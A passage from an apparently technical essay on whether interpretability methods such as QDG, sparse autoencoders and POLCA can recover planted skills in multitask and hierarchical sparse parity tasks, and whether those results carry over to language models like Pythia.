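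The irrelevant task bits are a bigger problem. The gradient for a hidden unit's input weights is proportional to the whole input, including the 97 random task bits that the subtask ignores. In the 1,500-unit network, a single subnetwork per subtask could capture the average of these bits but not their variation from input to input. This would leave an error of about 70 per cent in the input weights' gradient, even if the subnetworks separated the subtasks perfectly. Tuning L3D for a low error might therefore produce extra subnetworks that describe task bits instead of subtasks.

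### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder decomposes a network's activations rather than its weights. It turns the activations into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values.

Even on the 1,500-unit network, this wouldn't naturally give one feature per subtask. When a subtask's control bit is on, its three units have the activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) or (3, 2, 1), depending on how many of its task bits are on. If each feature is a direction of length one, the exact reconstruction with the smallest L1 penalty uses a separate feature for each nonzero activation, pointing in the same direction as that activation. For (3, 2, 1) the penalty is 3.7, compared with 6 for using one feature per unit.

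The ideal autoencoder would therefore have three features per subtask, one each for inputs with one, two and three relevant task bits on. We couldn't group these features by co-activation because they are never active together. On the eighth of inputs with no relevant task bits on, all the hidden units are inactive, so the autoencoder's input would contain no information about which subtask applies.

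*Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained sparse autoencoders on actual multitask sparse parity networks, with three subtasks of four bits and hidden layers of 16 to 256 units. Its purpose was to measure how many features a network represents compared with its number of neurons. To do this, it computes each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over a sample and defines the *effective number of features* as

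F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If n features have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is n. If a few features account for most of the activation, F is much smaller than the total number of features. In toy models where the true amount of compression was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. The paper also reports that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, systematically lowers F.

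But we can't tell from F whether the features match the subtasks. With three subtasks, a value of 3 could mean one feature for each, but any three features with equal shares would give the same value, whatever they respond to. A fall in F could mean either that the network has lost a subtask or that it now uses some features much more than others.

The power law makes the count even harder to interpret. Suppose an autoencoder had exactly one feature for each of the 500 subtasks in the standard task, all equally strong when active. The shares would then follow the subtask frequencies, and F would be about 24. Treating F as the number of subtasks found would lead to the wrong conclusion that the autoencoder had missed most of them.

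To test whether features match subtasks, an experimenter would need to record which subtask's inputs activate each feature, then remove that feature and check which skill strengths fall.

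## What happens when skills overlap or build on one another?

In multitask sparse parity, each input needs only one subtask. This makes the correct grouping easy to write down, but the task can't be used to test how a method handles inputs that draw on several skills. Other tasks combine skills, and some of them have a known answer.

Michaud and colleagues call an input *monogenic* if it depends on one quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on several, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. As a network trains, its loss on a monogenic input should drop once, when the network learns the relevant quantum. Its loss on a polygenic input should drop several times, and with many quanta the drops may merge into a smooth decline.

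Every input in multitask sparse parity is monogenic by construction, meaning that it needs only one subtask, but a trained network may divide the work differently. In the hand-built network with 1,100 units, each input relies on three units that pass bits along and one pair that finishes computing the parity, so an input that needs one subtask can still use several separate parts of the network.

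### One cluster per input

Suppose skill A is the parity of bits 1 and 4, and skill B is the parity of bits 2 and 6. A sample contains 100 inputs that need A, 100 that need B and 100 that need both. A method like QDG puts each input in exactly one cluster. The table compares what such a method can report with the true memberships.

| Inputs | Needs A | Needs B | With two clusters | With three clusters |
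|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for A | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| 100 for B | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 100 for both | yes | yes | 1 or 2 | 3 |

With only two clusters, each mixed input must be assigned to either A's or B's. If they all join A's cluster, B's cluster contains only half of the 200 inputs that need B. The choice may also be arbitrary. If the gradient of a mixed input were an equal blend of the gradients for A and B, its angular similarity to each would be 0.75, compared with 0.5 between A and B. The main eigenvector would then give A's inputs the value 1, B's inputs −1 and the mixed inputs 0, halfway between them.

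Three clusters can sort the sample perfectly by input type, giving an adjusted Rand index of 1 against those types. But the result would look like three unrelated skills, with no indication that the inputs in cluster 3 use the same skills as those in clusters 1 and 2. The number of possible clusters also grows very fast with the number of subtasks. Six subtasks have 63 possible combinations, and 500 have 124,750 pairs alone. Most of these would hardly ever appear in a sample of 10,000.

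A sparse combination of components avoids this. Each input gets a coefficient for every component, and most coefficients are zero. Inputs for A have coefficients (1, 0), inputs for B have (0, 1), and mixed inputs have (1, 1). Two components are enough here, and six would cover all 63 combinations.

However, a method that allows overlap won't necessarily find it. Adding a third component for "both" would let every input use one component, whereas the two-component description uses 1.33 on average. A method that only rewards sparsity would therefore add the third component, which recreates the problem with hard clusters. Parameter decomposition is partly protected against this because its components must add up to the network's weights, so it can't freely add a duplicate of A and B.

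### A composite that networks couldn't learn alone

In compositional multitask sparse parity (CMSP), several control bits can be on at once, so some inputs are polygenic. The curriculum experiment by Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four atomic subtasks of four bits each. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, so the answer was the parity of 16 bits.

Forty networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units were trained from different random seeds on an equal mix of the four atomic subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 were trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, although by then they had seen five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mix.

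This is less surprising given how hard large parities are to learn. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and choosing 15 of the 16 correctly predicts the parity no better than chance. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four atomic parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second, which reduces the composite to a parity of four values instead of 16 bits.

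Their depth comparison only partly fits this explanation. With a single hidden layer of 128 units, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and with 361 units, which gives about as many parameters as the two-layer network, 16 of 40 did. The shallow networks learned it much more slowly. But even without a second hidden layer in which to combine the parities, they did far better than the two-layer networks trained on the composite alone. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the atomic subtasks must also help in some other way. The subtasks might, for example, help the network identify which 16 bits matter.

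The size of the curriculum effect may be specific to this task. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that the effect is equally strong in real-world tasks.

### A fifth skill, or four skills reused?

The curriculum result makes CMSP awkward to score, because the composite could count as a fifth skill or as the four atomic skills working together. The data fit both descriptions, since two different networks can solve the task. The networks and calculations here are illustrations, not published results.

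One network reuses the atomic skills. Its first hidden layer has four units for each subtask, which compute a value gᵢ. This is the subtask's parity if its control bit is on, and 0 otherwise. Let s be the sum of the four values. The second hidden layer then computes the parity of s with four more units:

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3)

On atomic inputs, s is at most 1, so only ReLU(s) can be on. The other three units turn on only for composite inputs. The whole network has 20 hidden units.

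The other network treats the composite as a separate skill. It has a single hidden layer with four units for each atomic subtask, which switch off when any other control bit is on. Another 16 units compute the parity of all 16 bits when all four control bits are on. This takes 32 units. Removing parts of the two networks has different effects:

| Network | Part removed | Atomic subtask 1 | Other atomic subtasks | Composite |
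|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Subtask 1's four units | chance | unharmed | chance |
| Reuse | Last three units of the second layer | unharmed | unharmed | wrong on 7 of 16 inputs |
| Separate | Subtask 1's four units | chance | unharmed | unharmed |
| Separate | The 16 composite units | unharmed | unharmed | chance |

A correct grouping by input type has five groups in both cases, but the correct components differ. If the scoring requires a separate component for the 16-bit parity, a method that correctly decomposes the reuse network will lose points. The reuse network also has three units that only help combine the four answers, so "four skills reused" is not quite a complete description.

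Untrained combinations of control bits offer another way to tell the networks apart. If only control bits 1 and 2 are on, the reuse network still gives the right answer, while the separate network always outputs 0. A trained network that passed this test would very likely be reusing its atomic skills. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network's training included no inputs with only those two control bits on. Michaud and colleagues don't report such a test. Their pruning experiments don't settle the question either, because they tried to separate two composites from each other, not a composite from its own atomic subtasks.

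### Hierarchical sparse parity

*Hierarchical sparse parity*, which Minniti and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes skills build on one another in a fixed order. Its tasks form trees, and each task has its own pair of bits, whose parity is its *local parity*. The answer to a task at the root of a tree is its local parity. The answer to every other task is the NAND of its local parity and the answer to its parent, the task just above it. NAND gives 0 if both values are 1 and gives 1 otherwise.

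For example, suppose the parent uses bits 1 and 4 and the child uses bits 2 and 5. For the bits 110001, both local parities are 1, so the parent's answer is 1 and the child's is 0. For 110101, the parent's answer is 0 and the child's local parity is still 1, so the child's answer is 1.

Because the tasks use NAND, moving a local parity to another level of the tree usually changes the answer. If they used ordinary parity instead, each chain of tasks would reduce to one large parity, and the order wouldn't matter. The network is given only the random bits and an arbitrary label for the task, not the tree, the positions of the relevant bits or any intermediate answers.

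Knowing this structure still isn't enough to determine which skills each input requires. If the child's local parity is 0, the child's answer is 1 whatever the parent's answer is. Half of the child's inputs can therefore be answered without the parent's skill, even though the child's task as a whole depends on both skills. Fair scoring would require specifying whether skills are assigned to whole tasks or to single inputs.

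### Losses that fall in steps

When an answer is the NAND of two parities, the best possible loss depends on how many of the two the network has learned. If it has learned neither, it can learn only that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, and the loss is about 0.81 bits. If it has learned one, that parity determines the answer on half the inputs, and on the rest the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. If it has learned both, the loss is zero. If a network learns the two parities at different times, its loss should therefore fall in two steps.

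Minniti and colleagues tested this with 32 tasks. Each task combined a private skill, reading a single bit, with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. In the task they highlight, the network learned the private skill by step 750 and the shared one at about step 12,550. In between, the loss stayed near 0.5 bits. The network eventually learned all 32 tasks, although its performance on four was no longer perfect at the end of training. These results come from a single run, and the researchers note that the stepwise drop in loss doesn't establish that the network computes the two skills separately internally.

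The staircase has other limits as a way to detect skills. The plateau is at 0.5 bits whichever skill the network learns first, so its height can't identify the skill. Whether a staircase appears also depends on how the skills combine. In CMSP, a network that has learned three of the four atomic parities still can't predict the composite better than chance, so its best possible loss remains one bit until it has learned all four. So an input can be polygenic even if its loss curve drops only once.

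### Frequency can decide whether networks reuse a skill

Networks sometimes learn child tasks before their parents, and the exact counts show how strongly this depends on frequency. Minniti and colleagues used 48 tasks on two levels and three random seeds, which gave 96 comparisons between a child and its parent. They varied only how often the children appeared relative to the parents:

| Frequency of children relative to parents | Child learned first |
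|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A network that learns a child first can't be building on a finished version of the parent. To check whether it had found a shortcut instead, the researchers reconstructed the overall loss curve in two ways. The first treated each task as a separate skill, and the second counted a task only once the network had also learned its parent. When children were five times as frequent, the first reconstruction had an error of 0.070 bits and the second 0.136 bits. At a ratio of 1.1 the two reconstructions were identical, so the loss curve provides no evidence there about which description is right.

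In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks, depth by itself made little difference. Each extra level added only about 14 per cent to learning time, which was almost inversely proportional to a task's frequency. By contrast, networks couldn't learn the CMSP composite at all without its atomic subtasks.

The way the two tasks combine skills probably explains much of this. The answer to a NAND has a correlation of about −0.58 with each of its two parities, so a network that finds one of them immediately improves at the child task. A composite parity has zero correlation with each of its atomic parities, so finding one doesn't help the network with the composite task. The experimenter knows the hierarchical task's tree, but whether it describes the network depends partly on the training frequencies.

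### Recovering overlapping skills from checkpoints

Minniti and colleagues studied number naming with a method that allows one prediction to use several skills. They trained a small Transformer, with three layers of width 32, to name 300 numbers, such as 346, in English. They then tried to recover its quanta from checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training.

The method starts with the *priority* of each prediction, which estimates how much a training step reduces that prediction's loss. For a small step this is

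η · ⟨∇L(e), ∇L(train)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, e is a single prediction, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of its gradient with the gradient for the whole training set. Calculating this for every prediction and every interval between checkpoints gives a large table for each layer. The method approximates the table as

P(e, t) ≈ Σ_q a_q(e) · ρ_q(t).

Here a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e belongs to candidate quantum q and 0 otherwise, and the nonnegative function ρ_q(t) describes when training built that quantum. A prediction can belong to several quanta. The method adds one candidate at a time and stops when the next would explain less than 3 per cent of the layer's original variation. This produced 13 candidates.

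These candidates captured 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in priority on new predictions, depending on the layer. An ordinary factorisation with the same number of terms but no restrictions on their values captured 75 to 79 per cent. Some of the gap was unavoidable because the candidates can't represent negative priority, which means that a training step made a prediction worse. About a fifth of the total priority was negative.

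The researchers next built a smaller model whose units had to follow the recovered memberships. It predicted the same next word as the original network 84.7 per cent of the time. But errors accumulated over whole number names, and the smaller model got 45.7 per cent of new names entirely right, compared with 70.3 per cent for the original.

Each quantum was matched to a simple description of what it might represent, such as "the word comes after *hundred*", and the match was tested on new data. The median F1 score was 0.698, and 6 of the 13 quanta reached 0.7. The smaller units inside the quanta looked somewhat better, with 23 of 39 above 0.7, but their scores counted only the predictions on which the surrounding quantum was active.

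This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than recovering planted skills. The scoring is based on the best description of each quantum and doesn't penalise the method for missing a skill or finding one twice. Two pairs of quanta received identical descriptions. The researchers had also written a number-naming program with 20 quanta, which could in principle have served as a stricter answer key, but they used it to train other networks and didn't score the 13 candidates against it.

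The recovered model had no unit that reliably handled zeros, as in 3002, and the original network also made its largest errors on such numbers. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether the method correctly found that the network lacked this skill or missed a mechanism spread over many units. Minniti and colleagues say their evidence doesn't rule out the second explanation.

On parity, the method would also count two subtasks as one quantum if a network learned them at the same time, because it separates quanta within a layer by when they formed during training. Giving the subtasks equal frequencies would therefore be a harder test than the standard power law.

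### Finding the carry in addition

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* tested overlapping skills on the addition of two three-digit numbers. Each sum has four output digits, and each digit position has its own skill. Carrying is another skill, and computing a digit requires it when the column to the right adds up to 10 or more. Computing the tens digit of 127 + 415, for example, requires both the tens-position skill and carrying.

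The network was a three-layer Transformer with about 9 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps. The test data had 1,250 sums, or 5,000 output digits. Plain loss curves did not show the carry. To find it, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) splits each change in loss into contributions from different directions in weight space.

POLCA takes its directions from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Every 200 steps it adds the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, 50 in total. For an output digit x and a direction b, the main part of the loss change between two checkpoints is

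⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩.

To calculate how much movement along a direction b changed a digit's loss, POLCA multiplies the slope of the loss along b by how far the weights moved that way. It then adds a correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each digit along each direction.

The method discards directions along which the average loss rises. For each remaining direction, it drops the digits whose own loss rises (about 2,360 of the 5,000 on average) and clusters the rest. Since it clusters each direction separately, the same output digit can belong to a position cluster along one direction and a carry cluster along another.

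The table gives the cluster with the largest share of carries for several versions of the experiment. Recall is the share of carries that the cluster contains, excluding digits that the clustering algorithm marked as outliers. *Loss change allocation* is an older method that divides the change in loss among individual weights.

| What the clustering used | Share with a carry | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
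| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0.617 |
| Change in plain loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0.678 |
| Loss change allocation | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.848 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.838 |

The plain-loss result of 0.514 is even weaker than it looks. If the input digits are uniformly random, the tens digit receives a carry 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5 per cent, so a random cluster of hundreds digits would score nearly as high.

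POLCA clearly did better, but part of its advantage comes from having more attempts. The table reports its best clusters from as many as 50 directions, while plain loss allowed only one clustering. The comparison with loss change allocation is fairer, because that method also had 50 attempts. The researchers also chose the directions and clustering settings partly by how well they worked on this arithmetic task, which would not be possible on a new task whose skills are unknown.

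The Hessian directions seem helpful but not essential for finding the carry, since random directions gave a share of 0.902. They made a bigger difference to the share of clusters that changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. That share was 35.5 per cent with Hessian directions and 3.1 per cent with random ones.

### Which tasks come with an answer?

The tasks differ in what the experimenter knows and in which methods anyone seems to have tried on them:

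| Task | What the experimenter knows | Inputs that need several skills | Unsupervised methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity | The subtask for every input | None | QDG, and sparse autoencoders used to count features |
| CMSP | Every subtask that each input selects | Composites | None; the pruning used labels |
| Hierarchical sparse parity | The tree and the bits for each task | Tasks below the root | None; the researchers tracked known functions |
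| Three-digit addition | Each digit's position and whether it needs a carry | Digits with a carry | Clustering of plain loss, loss change allocation and POLCA |
| Number naming | The rules for naming numbers | Most words | Checkpoint-based recovery |

For addition and number naming, the known answer describes the inputs and the usual human procedure. A network could add numbers without carrying as taught in school, so a method that finds no cluster for carrying may still describe the network accurately.

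CMSP is probably the best place to test overlapping membership, because its control bits list every subtask an input selects. An experimenter could match each recovered component to an atomic subtask and calculate an F1 score over all the inputs that select that subtask, including composites. QDG doesn't allow overlap, so it would score badly even if it sorted the input types perfectly, while a method that allows overlap could get a perfect score. Whether the composite counts as a separate skill would still depend on the trained network, so the experimenter would need the removal tests before deciding whether to expect a fifth component.

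## Does success on this task carry over to language models?

Researchers don't specify a language model's skills in advance, so a method that finds the predefined subtasks in multitask sparse parity may still fail on a language model. QDG is the best case to examine because Michaud and colleagues ran it on both.

### What QDG found in two small models

The main experiment used the smallest of seven Pythia models, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. The sample was 10,000 tokens on which the smallest model had a loss below 0.1 nats, so it gave each correct token a probability of at least 90 per cent.

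To remove copying, Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. They describe this filter as not very comprehensive, so some copying probably remained. They also left out the embedding and unembedding gradients, as well as those of the layers that rescale activations, which had seemed less informative in toy experiments.

Michaud and colleagues show clusters from a run with 400 clusters, which averaged 25 tokens each. They found many of the clusters coherent, but they judged this by reading them and give no count. In most, the correct answer was the same token throughout. The cluster for continuing a numerical sequence is better evidence, because its correct answers were many different numbers, so sorting the sample by correct answer could not have produced it.

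They also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple short stories. This sample again had 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters, but the loss limit was one bit, so the model needed to give the correct token a probability of only 50 per cent. Many clusters were simple recurring patterns, such as "time" after "Once upon a". More interesting clusters included one of commas after phrases about time and another that seemed to involve choosing a noun the story had already mentioned.

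These are early results, and Michaud and colleagues expected better methods to follow. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* later compared clustering plain loss curves with POLCA, another clustering method, on English text. Clustering plain loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that are split into several tokens. POLCA found a similar skill and some others. Adversarial parameter decomposition has since been used to divide a larger language model's weights into parts, but that work also had no list of true skills to check the parts against.

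### How much does the slope show?

Michaud and colleagues made one quantitative check. For the first six Pythia models, the average loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They excluded the seventh model, which has 6.4 billion parameters, because it didn't fit the trend. If every quantum needs the same number of parameters, an exponent of 0.083 implies a rank-frequency slope of about −1.08 for the quanta. The slope for QDG's clusters was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues considered the two values compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

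An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope is very large here. The theory depends on α, the slope's magnitude minus one, so slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. If a model learned ten times as many quanta, it would still have 91 per cent of its reducible loss (the part that learning more skills could remove) with α = 0.04, 36 per cent with α = 0.44, and 83 per cent with the expected value of 0.083.

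The parity result makes the agreement look weaker still. On the parity task, the true slope was −1.4, but QDG's clusters gave −1.1. A measurement of −1.1 on Pythia would have seemed to confirm the expected −1.08 almost perfectly. One parity network isn't enough to derive a correction for language models, but it shows that a measured slope can be close to the expected value even when the true exponent is very different.

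The two Pythia slopes also describe different tokens. QDG clustered tokens that the model already predicted well, which contribute little to the average loss. Most of that loss comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. The skills needed for easy and hard tokens might follow the same power law, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### How language differs from planted subtasks

In multitask sparse parity, control bits mark which skill each input needs. Text has no such bits, so a language model has to work out which skill to use. To continue a numbered list, for example, it has to recognize from the text that there is a list and that the next item needs a number. The parity task removes most of this work, so a method can succeed on it by reading the control bits, which wouldn't help with text.

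The losses are also distributed differently. On a parity subtask, the loss is about one bit before the network learns the subtask and about zero afterwards. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of the seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the distribution did not have two peaks.

This doesn't rule out discrete skills, because text is often unpredictable. When a story introduces a new character, no skill lets the model reliably predict which name the writer chose. Even if each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all, the lowest possible loss will differ from token to token, which could blur two peaks into one broad distribution.

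Loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes, although on some it fell in a single drop. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual curves as polygenic. This explanation can fit almost any curve, because a sharp drop can count as one quantum and a smooth decline as many small ones. They acknowledge that the interpretation assumes their hypothesis is true, so the curves aren't strong evidence for it.

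The last difference is that researchers have no agreed list of language skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute, a set of 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task turns "run" into "running", and a composite task also puts the result in capitals. Across nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, composite tasks mostly emerged after the tasks they were built from.

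An experimenter could mix prompts from these tasks and test whether a method groups them correctly. But Liu and colleagues don't claim that their simple tasks are the units a model uses. A model might produce "RUNNING" in two steps, or it might have learned the capitalised word directly. The experimenter would have to look inside the model to decide which components to expect, as with the composite task in CMSP.

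### Are language skills discrete?

If language models don't learn discrete skills, a method that counts planted subtasks may have nothing comparable to count in them. Michaud and colleagues call their assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest", and say that a smooth underlying process might explain scaling more simply. The average loss would be smooth either way, so several later studies have looked at more detailed evidence.

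#### The loss on single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from one level to another, and defined the token's learning time as the centre of the fall.

They then replaced the individual falls with one average shape, placed at each token's learning time. This closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell, whether they varied training steps, data or model size. The learning times roughly followed a power law. So the smooth scaling curve seems to depend mainly on when the model learns each token, as the quantization theory predicts.

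This supports the idea that learning is concentrated in time, but it is weaker evidence for discrete skills. Wang and colleagues chose the sigmoid in advance, and because its width can vary, it can fit a slow decline as well as a sudden drop. They say they use it to find each token's main learning event, not to claim that the loss follows it exactly. If the loss on a token falls in two stages, a single sigmoid may capture only the larger one. This may be why their results look more step-like than the curves Michaud and colleagues saw.

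A single drop in a token's loss may also reflect several skills. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to predict a token only once it has learned every pattern needed to do so. A token that needs five patterns could then have a single drop. The study doesn't identify the patterns, so it can't show which tokens depend on the same skill.

#### Many copies of the same model

An apparently sudden drop could also be noise in one training run. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size from different random seeds and checking whether their average loss falls smoothly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, and their results suggest that the average is the wrong thing to check.

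Suppose three of ten small models have learned a skill and have zero loss on it, while the other seven have a loss of one bit. The average loss is 0.7 bits. If seven of ten larger models have learned it, the average is 0.3 bits. The average can therefore fall smoothly as models get larger even though no single model has partly learned the skill. This pattern is visible only in the full distribution of results.

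Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into a high group and a low group. The two groups remained under a continuous measure based on loss instead of exact-match accuracy, so the split wasn't just caused by marking each answer right or wrong. The chance of a model being in the high group rose fairly gradually with size.

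The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, then trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored close to zero, while the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing among four options. The losses also split clearly into two groups. When the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same mixture, every version scored around 25 per cent or higher.

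This is good evidence that a model can either have or lack a skill, but the skill was modest. The models that scored near zero mostly failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models differed in whether they had learned the answer format, not in whether they knew the subject. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller intervention than training a language model from scratch.

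#### Changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models trained from scratch at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One of their four tasks was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did.

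The probability of the correct answer stayed low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The time of the jump varied between seeds. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the tokens they compared improved at similar times across three runs. The two studies used different tokens and models, so both could be right, but we can't safely assume that a skill is always learned at a fixed time.

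Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jump. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, and using more heads recovered more. A skill can therefore appear suddenly and still be spread over many parts of the network, so evidence that skills are discrete does not show that each has its own component.

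The same study included a synthetic task very close to multitask sparse parity. A one-layer Transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the original bits. It learned the parities in sudden jumps, with long plateaus between them. But when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately, so the plateaus came from the difficulty of finding those bits.

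Finding two of the three bits in a parity doesn't help a network predict the answer, but partial information often helps in predicting language. A language model can lower its loss by predicting that the next word is probably a noun, even if it can't predict which noun. Parity networks may therefore make skills look more discrete than most language skills are.

#### Skills that arrive gradually

Sudden and gradual learning can also occur in the same network. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes Transformers that learn to solve algebra problems using facts given in the input. They first learned to predict punctuation and then to copy a fact from the input, each with a sharp drop in loss. They learned later skills, such as recognising an identity element and ruling out wrong answers, gradually and together.

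A stable order of learning doesn't show that skills are discrete, because tasks that improve gradually could also reach the same accuracy level in a stable order. Liu and colleagues found that different models reached fixed accuracy levels on their 91 tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But they didn't measure how abruptly accuracy rose on each task, and their checkpoints were about 20 billion training tokens apart.

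POLCA adds some evidence for hidden steps. On English text, it found sudden changes along particular directions in weight space while the loss on the same tokens was falling smoothly. But it searched many directions for such changes, so finding some doesn't show that the rest of the improvement also happens in steps.

The recent evidence makes it fairly likely that language models learn some skills all at once, but it doesn't establish that everything they learn consists of discrete skills. A method that must assign every token to a quantum relies on this stronger claim, while a method that looks for a few well-defined mechanisms doesn't.

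### What can a parity result tell us?

Any method should find skills more easily in multitask sparse parity than in language, because each input needs only one skill and contains a label for it, and the experimenter knows how many skills to look for. A method that fails on this task will probably struggle with text too, but success may depend on conditions that text lacks.

Failing a parity test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 90 per cent of the methods that work on language models would pass the test, and so would 60 per cent of the methods that don't. If we initially give a method a 50 per cent chance of working on language models, a pass raises that to 60 per cent and a failure lowers it to 20 per cent.

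The argument depends on good methods rarely failing the test. If some oddity of parity meant that only 60 per cent of good methods passed, good and bad methods would pass equally often, and we would learn nothing from the result.

Parity has only two possible answers, which could make QDG split a subtask in two. That failure might not carry over to text. If QDG groups the inputs correctly using the gradient of the output instead of the loss, the earlier failure is little evidence about how QDG would perform on language.

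It also isn't a failure if a method finds no separate neurons for subtasks that share them.

Other failures on parity would suggest that a method will also fail on language models. Predicting text probably requires many rare skills, so a method that merges all the rare parity subtasks is likely to merge rare language skills too. And if QDG still mixed up subtasks with a balanced sample, the changed gradient, and a network known to keep the subtasks separate, there would be little reason to expect it to do better on text.

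This argument doesn't yet count for or against QDG, because nobody has published a score for how well its parity clusters match the subtasks. The evidence for its language clusters therefore comes mostly from people reading them.

Success would be stronger evidence that a method works on language models if the test were harder, without the control-bit gradients and with some inputs that need several subtasks. Suppose these changes cut the pass rate from 60 to 20 per cent for methods that fail on language models, while methods that work on them still passed 90 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that a method works on language models from 50 to about 82 per cent.
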